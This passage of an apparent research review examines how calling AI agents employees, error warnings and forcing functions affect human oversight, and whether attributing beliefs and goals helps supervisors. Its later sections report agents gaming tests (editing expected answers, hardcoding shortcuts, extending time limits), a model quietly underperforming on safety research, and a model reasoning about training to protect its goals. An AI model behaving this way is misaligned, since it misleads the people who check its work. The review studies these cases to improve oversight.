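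Some accounts were more careful. The abstract for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) gives the 16% figure only for the subgroup and reports little evidence of an effect outside it. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, based on an interview with Wiles, reports that the label changed little for most managers.

Claims about trust and job fears come from other sources. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that treating agents as employees erodes professional identity and trust. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports that managers were 13% more likely to say they were uncertain about their professional identity when leaders framed AI as people.

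In the March draft, the evidence on identity and trust comes from correlations in the first survey. Managers whose leaders called AI a teammate worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use AI. But firms that talk this way may also be automating more work, which would worry employees whatever leaders called the software. In the experiment, 21% of the tool group feared for their jobs, and the AI employee label changed that share by less than one percentage point.

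### What the label included

The label "AI employee" came with several other changes. ALEX-3 had a name, a place on the chart and six months on the team, whereas the tool was new. The tool group also read that they had drafted the documents themselves with the tool's help, while the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted them.

Each of these could affect how carefully someone reads. Six months without a reported problem is a reason to expect decent work, and people may check their own draft differently from one a subordinate hands them. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. People could hold that belief about quality without thinking the system has a mind.

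The description presented ALEX-3 as a generative AI system that used natural language processing, and did not suggest that it thinks, feels or wants anything. Managers in the AI employee group had therefore just read a plain statement that the drafter was software. If the label did impair their review, the statement did not prevent it.

Researchers could vary the parts of the description separately to find out which ones matter. One group might read about a nameless tool that the department has used for six months, another about a named agent that is new to the department, and a third about an agent with an entry on the organisation chart but no name. Researchers would also need to ask managers how much of a mind they saw in each system, which was not among this experiment's main outcomes.

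### The human employee

Across all managers, F1 was almost the same for the human employee as for the AI tool, with a difference of −0.001. If managers checked less carefully because a drafter seemed human, they should have done worst with the human employee, but they did not.

In firms with agents on the org chart, managers who thought they were reviewing a person's work did slightly better than those who thought it came from a tool. Their F1 was about 5 points higher, and they requested costly reviews about 14 points less often. These estimates are no more precise than those for the AI employee, but they are in the opposite direction. So human-likeness alone cannot explain the drop in error detection.

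It could still matter in combination with something else. Managers might expect a machine to be consistent and an employee to take responsibility for mistakes, and check less closely only when one system seems to offer both. The human description also introduced Alex as a recent hire, which ALEX-3's did not, and this could have encouraged closer checking.

The comparison matters for the advice against anthropomorphism because it suggests that removing human features from an agent may not restore careful review. People sometimes review human work carefully, using habits such as learning what a particular colleague tends to get wrong. Calling an agent an employee might do no harm if managers applied the same habits to it.

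### Whether a second review makes up the difference

Managers in the subgroup who read about an AI employee caught fewer errors but asked for more help. Wiles told HCAMag that they were "kicking it down the road". But under the reward scheme, asking for help was the right choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half the errors. Managers caught about 40% on average, so asking was probably right for most of them. Only about half of the tool group asked, which was probably too few.

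Wiles and colleagues measured how often managers made the right choice, which was to request a review after performing poorly and decline one after performing well. In firms with agents on the chart, this rate rose by about 17 percentage points with the AI employee label, from roughly 51%. Managers may not have become better judges of their own work, because if most of them had missed over half the errors, any increase in requests would have produced more right choices.

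Suppose that a second reviewer catches 41% of whatever the first one missed. With the tool label, managers in the subgroup caught about 37% of the errors and half of them requested a review:

0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.41 ≈ 0.50

With the AI employee label, they caught about 30% and 72% of them requested a review:

0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.41 ≈ 0.51

On these assumptions, the organisation would catch about half the errors with either label, but the AI employee label would lead to 22 extra reviews for every hundred managers. The assumptions may be optimistic, because errors that one reviewer misses are often hard for the next one to catch too. If the second reviewer caught only 20% of the remaining errors, the organisation would catch about 43% of all errors with the tool label and 40% with the AI employee label.

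As Heil points out, the researchers did not observe any later review, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The result depends on what a second reviewer does. Someone who assumes that the first manager has already checked the document may only skim it, and then the first manager's weaker review would matter more.

### The accountability explanation

Wiles and colleagues attribute the subgroup result to a shift in who seems responsible. People tend to check more carefully when they expect to answer for the outcome. Managers may feel that a draft made with a tool is their own, as they would with a spreadsheet, but that an employee's mistakes belong to the employee. In HCAMag, Wiles gives the example of someone who calls a spreadsheet Steve and eventually believes that Steve made the mistake.

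A company can retrain, discipline or dismiss a human employee, but an AI system faces no such consequences. People assign responsibility to the AI, but only people and organisations can be held accountable for its mistakes. The researchers call this an "accountability wedge". One manager told them that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that employees became lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology.

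Uncertainty about responsibility seems to be common. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) covers a Wharton School study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI systems go wrong.

But the experiment does not show that the shift in accountability caused the weaker review. Managers divided the 100 points after finishing the task, so those who knew they had reviewed the documents badly may have assigned more responsibility to the AI as a result.

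A comparison in the paper's appendix also counts against the explanation that feeling less responsible is enough to make managers check less carefully. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, the AI employee label shifted about 6 points of accountability from the manager to the AI, but it changed F1 by only 0.005 and hardly affected requests for further review. Like any subgroup finding, this could be a chance result.

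A direct test would vary managers' accountability while keeping the description of the drafter the same. Every manager would review work from ALEX-3, but half would first read that they would have to explain any missed error to their own supervisor. If the explanation is right, those managers should find more errors, and the benefit should be largest in firms that list AI agents on their organisation chart.

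### Who takes the blame in a human–AI team

Other experiments have found that people can assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team consisted of a human and either an AI or a second human, and it was unclear which member had caused the mistake.

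Participants assigned the human on a team 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI rather than a human. They did so both when judging somebody else and when imagining themselves as that person. In the fourth study, those who imagined themselves on the team took 55.6 points with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one.

Nyilasy and colleagues' findings seem to contradict Wiles and colleagues' explanation, perhaps because the two teams made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human teammate, whereas the 9-point drop in managers' own accountability comes from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. Wiles and colleagues' experiment also had a human group, which allows a closer comparison with Nyilasy and colleagues' results. In firms without agents on the chart, managers took about 4 points more accountability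 when the drafter was an AI employee than when it was a person, as Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, though the difference was not statistically significant. In firms with agents on the chart, managers took about 6 points less accountability for the AI employee's work than for the person's.

Perceived autonomy might explain the reversal. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held the human more responsible because they saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. An agent with a place on the organisation chart, assigned tasks and some authority to act may seem freer, and so a more suitable target for blame. Neither team tested this explanation, and Wiles and colleagues did not ask managers how autonomous ALEX-3 seemed.

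Nyilasy and colleagues also found that differences in perceived mind did not explain the shift. A notice that an agent has no thoughts or feelings might therefore do little to change whom people hold responsible. Describing what the agent may do without approval, and who can overrule it, would address its autonomy directly.

The four studies are limited evidence about oversight. The researchers did not preregister them, and the participants read about a mistake that had already happened. Someone who accepts responsibility in an imagined scandal may still skim a budget when busy. People might also blame the human because they think the human should have been checking the AI.

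### Naming who is responsible

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the same concern about blame to the language of law and policy. It argues that a phrase such as "AI makes a decision" draws attention away from the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and decided to use the output. It recommends that laws describe systems with operational verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and name the organisation responsible for each step. Instead of saying that "AI verifies identity", a law could specify which contractor runs the face-matching software and under what thresholds.

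The experiment offers limited support for the first recommendation. It tested giving the AI a job title and a place on a team, not changing the verbs used to describe it, and found no average effect on review. A firm could also follow the rule about verbs while keeping the arrangement that worries Wiles and colleagues. The sentence "ALEX-3 classified 40 invoices" uses an approved verb, but it still presents ALEX-3 as the one who did the work and does not identify who is responsible for it.

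Naming a responsible person would deal with that problem whether or not the agent has a human name. Wiles and colleagues similarly recommend that each agent have a human owner who is explicitly accountable, with minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work. This is also sensible because somebody needs the authority to stop an agent and correct its output. But the experiment didn't test it in any of its three groups, so its effect on error detection is unknown. An owner with 20 minutes to review the work of 40 agents might feel fully accountable and still miss most of the errors.

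## Experiments that warn people about errors instead

The videos, interfaces and job titles in the experiments so far changed how people thought of an AI. Researchers can instead warn people that the AI makes mistakes, to reduce automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* defines as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information.

Automation bias can be large even among experts. The same review describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists were 82% accurate when the suggestion was correct and 46% accurate when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, so the bias doesn't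 seem to require a human-like system.

### Warnings about a biased medical AI

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed a fictional disease from tissue images. Each image mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common.

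Participants first classified 60 samples while an AI recommended "positive" or "negative". The AI was wrong about ten samples, all with the same 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The researchers measured how much of the AI's bias participants had picked up from their errors on the type of sample it had got wrong.

In experiment 1, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. In experiment 2, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Experiment 3 repeated this warning with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI.

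| Experiment and message | Errors on the type the AI got wrong | Errors on other samples | Errors on the same type once the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 2% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 1% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 1% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 2% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 1% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 1% | 24% |
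| 3: warning, but no AI | 4% | 3% | 6% |

The messages in experiment 1 had a fairly small overall effect (partial η² = .043, or about 4% of the variation not explained by other factors). The "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not reliably differ, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors helps more than emphasising accuracy. Once the AI was off, there were no reliable differences between any of the groups.

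The warning worked best in Experiment 2, where it roughly halved people's errors on the cases the AI handled poorly, both while the AI was on and after the researchers switched it off (partial η² = .039, p = .005).

In experiment 3, the same warning made no reliable difference between warned and unwarned AI users, either while the AI was on or after it was turned off. Once it was off, only the unwarned users differed reliably from people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the bias people picked up, but testing the warning's effect requires comparing warned and unwarned users directly.

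Experiments 2 and 3 used the same warning and nearly the same task, so it makes sense to combine their results. In a weighted average calculated from the published means and standard deviations, the reduction in errors was about 9 percentage points with the AI on (95% interval 1 to 16) and 12 points with it off (5 to 18). The warning therefore probably had some effect, and the evidence is stronger that it reduced the bias that remained once the AI was off than that it reduced the errors people accepted while the AI was on.

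In experiment 3, warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than people working alone, about 3.8 compared with 1.9 on the first 60 samples. The AI prevented a few errors on the samples it got right but caused more on the ten it got wrong.

### When extra caution is cheap

The warnings took seconds to read and led people to reject very little good advice. In experiment 2, participants rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations and almost no more of its right ones. They became better at telling the two apart, even though the warning contained nothing about which recommendations were wrong.

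The warning could still work because the task was easy. Participants could see the colours, and those who worked alone rarely made mistakes. Their answers would have conflicted with the AI's on about 11 of the 60 samples, and they would have been right on nearly 10 of those. Any message that made people rely on their own judgement of the colours would have improved their accuracy.

The same caution does more harm when people are less accurate than the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants were right about whether to follow it in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how much detail came with the advice. They would have been right in 75% if they had always followed it.

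*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a reliance disclaimer on harder questions. Its 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. A second group saw uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and a third had to work out the answer from advice that left it implicit. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also counts the good advice people accept, so they seem mostly to have made people more cautious.

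A reviewer of an agent's work may face either situation. Looking up whether a directory has a backup takes a minute, so a warning that prompts the reviewer to do it adds little work. If checking means repeating a week of analysis, the reviewer may only be able to guess or ask for a second review, which also takes a colleague's time.

### Errors that people see for themselves

People also learn that a system is unreliable by watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and these were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

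The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were not reliably lower after errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) than after errors on complex ones (25 cents). Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more, so here too beliefs changed without a matching change in behaviour.

If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. Bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20. Participants were already wary after seeing nine successes in ten, and four more failures made them only slightly warier. Some may have doubted their own ability to write a good request, which success also depended on.

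Visible errors made people more cautious about using the tool, so they missed some chances to use it when it would probably have worked. The average bids do not show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid, and nobody had to find a mistake in the tool's output.

### Requiring people to think before they accept

Users can carry on as before after a warning, whereas a cognitive forcing function, a design feature, makes them think before they can proceed, for example by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own.

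*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. However, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among those who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Giving an answer first doesn't stop people from abandoning it either. Participants in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues identified each target before the robot responded, and still reversed about two-thirds of their answers when it disagreed. Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also answered first. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so they don't show how much answering first helped.

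In principle, an independent answer should help reviewers tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, because they can look for errors where the two disagree. But a fall in overreliance alone can't confirm this, because greater caution would also reduce overreliance.

Before seeing a disk-clearing agent's plan, the reviewer could list the directories that are safe to delete. The directory of temperature readings would not be on the list, so the plan to delete it would stand out. This would take a few minutes per run and work only if the reviewer knew the files. For a long coding task, the same approach could mean doing much of the work twice.

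A less demanding option is to ask people a question about the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. After seeing the work, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

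People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered a failed step (p = .008), and judged the work more accurately overall (p = .04). They also rejected sound work least often, though that could be chance. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend the assumptions question. But people who were asked it did not do reliably better than the control group, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to add a question at all.

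In the paper's own statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the estimated odds of an accurate judgement in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment can't establish whether the question improves discrimination.

The questions did not measurably increase the mental load people reported. However, Ghosh and colleagues note that in an influential 2021 experiment, the forcing functions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Users' opinions are also a poor guide to what works. In the new experiment, people thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, although those who answered it accepted the most flawed work.

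### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes awareness of automation bias part of human oversight. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to stay aware that they may come to accept a system's output automatically or too readily. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

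These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

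An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that tidies a researcher's files probably would not. Even for high-risk agents, Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects how design and working context cause the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective.

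The Deusto experiments give a further reason to doubt that awareness is enough. In experiment 3, 81% of unwarned AI users and 85% of warned users said they had noticed errors. Both groups estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations. However, the Deusto warnings were about the AI's fallibility, while Article 14 concerns overseers' awareness of their own tendency to over-rely, which none of the warnings mentioned.

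### Error warnings and warnings about minds

The evidence for error warnings is somewhat better than the evidence for warnings about minds. Vicente and Matute measured how many wrong recommendations people accepted, and warned participants accepted fewer in two of their three experiments. Chen and colleagues' machine video did not measurably change overall reliance. It made people more cautious about contradictory responses, but Chen and colleagues did not show that this improved accuracy.

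But none of these experiments gave some people an error warning and others a warning about minds, and their tasks differed too much for a fair comparison between experiments. The Deusto participants could check every recommendation at a glance, while Chen and colleagues' participants faced surprising trivia questions that they often got wrong. A general error warning might have done no better than the video on the trivia questions, and the video might have made people examine the tissue samples more carefully.

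The error warnings that researchers tested were also so vague that their advantage is easy to overstate. A reviewer who is told "20% of the recommendations are wrong" has a reason to check but doesn't know where to start. The Deusto AI made all its mistakes on one kind of sample, and none of the messages identified that kind. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, a general warning will more often be a false alarm, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that the remaining mistakes will be harder to spot because the output will look more convincing. A warning about where a particular agent fails would avoid both problems, but writing one requires a close study of that agent's failures.

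## Evidence and arguments that attributing mental states can help

Some researchers and philosophers argue that describing an AI system by its beliefs and goals can help people predict what it will do, and can make them warier of it. Advice against anthropomorphism rests on nearly the opposite view, that seeing a mind in an AI is a mistake that makes people trust it too much. If these researchers and philosophers are right, telling supervisors not to anthropomorphise could deprive them of a useful way of thinking.

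### Which mental states go with taking advice

Colombatto and colleagues found little evidence that people who think an AI is conscious will defer to it. In their experiment, described earlier, participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it was more conscious reported more trust in it but did not take more of its advice. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 50 times more likely if belief in its consciousness had no link with advice-taking than if it had a positive one.

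People who often used companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT than others did, yet took less of its advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts. They add that the pattern might differ for advice about relationships or mental health.

These are only correlations, and the experiment did not measure how well people detect errors. People who happened to receive more accurate advice did not take more of it, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were right. The results weaken one reason for warning people about consciousness, but they do not show that attributing a mind to an AI helps people review its output.

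### Suspicion of an offer that seems too good

People who attribute intentions to a machine can also distrust it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, studied the hidden drawbacks and motives that people infer when an offer seems unreasonably generous. They asked 664 Americans to imagine looking for parking when a robot or a man offered them a free space. For half the participants, the offer included $10 for taking the space. Each participant saw a picture of either the man or one of five robots, which ranged from a simple desktop device to a near copy of a man.

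The $10 made people more suspicious. Their ratings of hidden motives and risks averaged 4.55 out of 7, compared with 3.10 without the money, and they were about 17 percentage points less likely to park there. When they explained a robot's offer in their own words, the money also led them to mention its intentions, beliefs or desires more often, and its programming or a malfunction less often. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that people take the intentional stance to make sense of behaviour that breaks a social norm.

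This kind of suspicion could help someone who oversees an agent. Suppose an agent reports that it finished a day's data cleaning in four minutes and found no problems. A reviewer who asks what the agent was trying to achieve might suspect it had found a way to finish without doing the work.

The evidence that the stance caused the suspicion is weaker, because the researchers randomised the offer and not the explanation, so the $10 may have produced both the stance and the suspicion. Contrary to their hypothesis, people who rated the agent as more human-like overall were less suspicious of it. Part of that link is built into the rating scale, which counted words such as "creepy" and "scary" against human-likeness. But people who found the agent more rational, intelligent and intentional were also slightly less suspicious. They gave these ratings after reading the offer, so suspicion could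 have lowered the ratings, rather than higher ratings reducing suspicion.

In the randomised comparison between agents, the man drew the most suspicion, his robot copy came second, and the other four robots drew less. Overall, people may become suspicious when they look for a motive behind one strange action, but relax when they form a general impression of a sensible agent. There was no hidden drawback for participants to find, so the study cannot show whether their suspicion was accurate.

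### Working out what an AI knows

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others know, want or believe. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI assistance. People with stronger theory of mind did better than others when working with an AI, but not when working alone. Moment-to-moment changes in how well a user took the AI's perspective also correlated with changes in the quality of its responses.

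The finding about working alone counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that people with better theory of mind are just better at solving problems. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that such people are better at inferring what the AI knows, and adapt their requests accordingly. For example, someone who realises that an agent has no information about backups would mention that a directory holds the only copy of a month's readings.

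This skill is quite different from a tendency to see minds everywhere. It includes noticing what the AI does *not* know, which a person who imagines an all-round intelligent colleague might miss. The study is also correlational, and its participants were solving problems, not auditing finished work. It is a reason to be cautious about discouraging supervisors from thinking about what an agent knows, but it doesn't show that such thinking helps them catch errors.

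### Dennett's pragmatic argument

Dennett's case for the intentional stance, as with his chess computer, is practical, in that successful predictions justify the description. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains that Dennett denied that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction. He held that the stance works because it identifies "real patterns" in behaviour, which someone using only lower-level descriptions would miss.

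A good standard for supervisors is to attribute a mental state to an agent only while doing so helps them predict what the agent will do next. If a prediction fails, they should revise or drop the attribution, however natural it sounded.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) accepts that attributing mental states is often harmless shorthand. People say that a watch "thinks" it is a different time without treating the watch as able to think. The paper argues that this shorthand is more likely to mislead when applied to language models, because they often behave like people although they are built very differently. A user who tells a model to "think step by step" and gets a better answer may easily forget that the phrase was shorthand. The paper therefore recommends attending carefully to how the models work before describing them in human terms.

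### Whether beliefs predict what a model does

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned Dennett's standard into a statistical test. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a deduction game was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had scored higher. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision.

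Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they used this equation:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β greater than 0

α affects how strong the belief must be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer, and β determines how sharply the answer changes around that point. β must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, as it would for someone who acts on what they believe. Without a constraint like this, a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number, including nonsense.

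Some of the questions described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 10%, offered a bet that wins nine points or loses one, or told to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. All three imply a threshold of 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. A model that estimates a patient's risk at 15% should answer yes to all three, but no when the threshold is 20%.

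The most capable models behaved much like this. Using beliefs inferred from some answers, Smolin and Wilder could rank the other answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their predictions stayed accurate for a framing or subject area they had not used to fit the equation. Weaker models were much less predictable and often changed their decisions when the same choice was reworded as a bet.

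This is good evidence that "the model believes X" can be a useful description of current systems, and that it fits capable models better than weak ones. However, the researchers made their predictions with an equation and had many answers to work from, while a supervisor would have to work from a log. They also studied single decisions about one uncertain fact, while an agent may take hundreds of connected steps. They tested beliefs but not goals, and they predicted the models' answers without testing whether people could tell when those answers were wrong.

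### Shevlin's three frameworks

Shevlin sets aside consciousness and asks whether language models have mental states such as beliefs and desires, and whether users should speak as if they do. He compares three sets of answers.

Supporters of the "mindless machines" view answer no to both. They often argue that a language model only predicts the next word, so talk of beliefs is unnecessary. Shevlin replies that a complete explanation at one level doesn't rule out another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Scientists can describe human vision at all three levels, and a person who saw a bus still saw it even if scientists can describe what their brain cells did. Knowing that a model predicts the next word therefore doesn't settle whether it has beliefs.

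On the "mere roleplay" view, models have no mental states, but people may talk about them as they talk about characters in a novel. This explains why a model might claim to have a body or feelings. Shevlin sees two difficulties. First, companies often design chatbots to draw users into taking the character seriously, so keeping an ironic distance takes constant effort. Second, a character in a play behaves consistently because an actor with real intentions is playing it. If there is nothing comparable behind a model's character, it's unclear why treating the character as having goals works so well.

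The third view, which Shevlin finds promising, is that language models are "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind. On this view, belief varies by degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs, so a model's beliefs could have some but not all features of human beliefs.

Shevlin's most useful distinction for oversight is between "shallow" and "deep" mental states. People attribute shallow states, such as belief and desire, mainly from stable behaviour. Deep states, such as pain or nausea, depend on particular bodily or mental mechanisms. A supervisor can therefore reasonably say that an agent believed a directory was scrap without implying that it felt sorry about deleting it. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study saw ChatGPT in roughly this way, as fairly intelligent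 but with little capacity for experience.

*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) argues on evolutionary grounds, much as Nass and Reeves do, that people respond to fluent language models as agents even when they know better. If so, a supervisor who sets out to use only shallow terms for an agent could still come to treat it as a companion. Macrine expects changes to the interface to work better than education. Her hypothesis still needs testing, and it concerns conversation, which may not be much like reading a terse log of file operations.

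### An agent that alters its tests

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to fix a program that reads dates and fails three of its forty tests. The agent reports that all forty now pass, but the supervisor finds that it changed the expected answers in those three tests without changing the program.

| Explanation | What else the supervisor should expect | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| "It is pursuing a pass" | Other ways of passing without fixing the program | Skipped tests, special cases written for the test dates, results on new tests |
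| "It believed the tests were out of date" | Changes only where the tests conflict with the specification | The three changed answers against the specification |
| "It wants to please me" | An upbeat report | Unclear |

"It is pursuing a pass" is the most useful description for the supervisor. An agent could reach that goal by editing an expected answer, marking a test as optional or adding code that recognises the test dates. The commands for these have little in common, so a supervisor who searched only for edited answers would miss the other two. Their shared goal is a good example of what Dennett meant by a real pattern. The same description would fit the Sakana AI system that tried to extend its time limit instead of speeding up its experiments. Describing the agent this way also suggests a remedy, which is to stop it from editing tests and keep some tests hidden from it.

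"It believed the tests were out of date" might be the right explanation, because tests can contain mistakes. The supervisor can check by comparing the new answers with the specification. If they match, the agent may have done the right thing, although it should have reported the change.

The explanation "it wants to please me" does not identify any part of the program. It might even reassure the supervisor, since people usually forgive a wish to please. The supervisor could respond by telling the agent that honest reports of failure are welcome. That may help if the agent's behaviour depends on signs of approval, but the agent would still be able to edit the tests.

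The advantage of the first explanation may come from its precision rather than its mental vocabulary. A supervisor could take the design stance and say that training rewarded the system for passing tests, so it tends to pass them by any means available. If that claim about training is correct, this explanation leads to the same checks. An organisation could therefore ban the word "wants" from its incident reports without losing much, provided staff could still describe what an agent's behaviour is directed at. If staff took the ban to mean describing only commands and outputs, the reports would omit this useful information.

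Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a related case, in which researchers gave the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks whose tests it could not legitimately pass. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. After its correct solution proved too slow, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work for other lists. Searching for altered tests would not have exposed the shortcut, because Claude altered none, but a supervisor who thought Claude was aiming to pass the tests would have tried the code on a new list.

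The researchers also had Claude write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. During the coding task, the pattern for "desperate" became stronger after each failure and peaked when Claude considered cheating. Claude cheated more often when the researchers strengthened that pattern, and less often when they strengthened the one for "calm".

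Anthropic argues from this that refusing all anthropomorphic reasoning is also risky, because people may miss or misunderstand important behaviour. It doesn't claim that Claude feels desperate. In Shevlin's terms, "desperate" describes a deep state in people, but here it refers to a measurable pattern that affects what the model does. Most supervisors can't measure that pattern, but they can still expect cheating to become more likely after repeated failures, and look hardest at the runs with the most failed attempts. Whether this holds for other models needs to be tested.

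Other developers and evaluators have described recent failures in terms of doubts or goals. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. In October, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned about how its actions during training would shape future models, apparently to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Both descriptions suggest where to look for more failures, unlike a general statement that a model is sometimes unreliable.

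### When human motives mispredict an AI

Explaining an AI by human motives can mislead, because people tend to assume the AI shares their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted an AI's choices about risk, delayed rewards and sharing money. They overestimated how closely its choices would match both the average person's and their own. On the researchers' measure, people projected their own choices onto the AI with a strength of about 0.35 to 0.46, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 when predicting other people's choices. People who had more experience of AI or thought for longer did not project significantly less.

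People may also expect chatbots to behave better than they do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 participants predicted which traits a chatbot would show from the standing instructions they had written for it. Their predictions had some value, correlating with the model's internal activity for every trait the researchers could analyse. But participants overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. A supervisor with the same bias might expect a carefully instructed agent to be more honest than it is.

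Mistaken expectations can make a better system give worse results, as *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) shows. Suppose model A is right about 90% of sums and 60% of spelling questions, while model B is right about 80% and 50%. After seeing a few answers, people conclude that A is best at spelling, so they use A only for spelling and B only for sums. A will then be right 60% of the time and B 80%, although A is better at both tasks.

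These findings are good reasons not to assume that an agent has ordinary human motives and abilities, but they are less of a problem for a goal inferred from the agent's own record. A supervisor who says "it is trying to make the tests pass" has seen the altered tests and can check the prediction on the next run, without imagining what a person would have felt or chosen in the agent's place. Still, many attributions probably begin as guesses about what a person would do, and nobody has shown that supervisors reliably replace these guesses with better ones.

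### When the stated reason is not the cause

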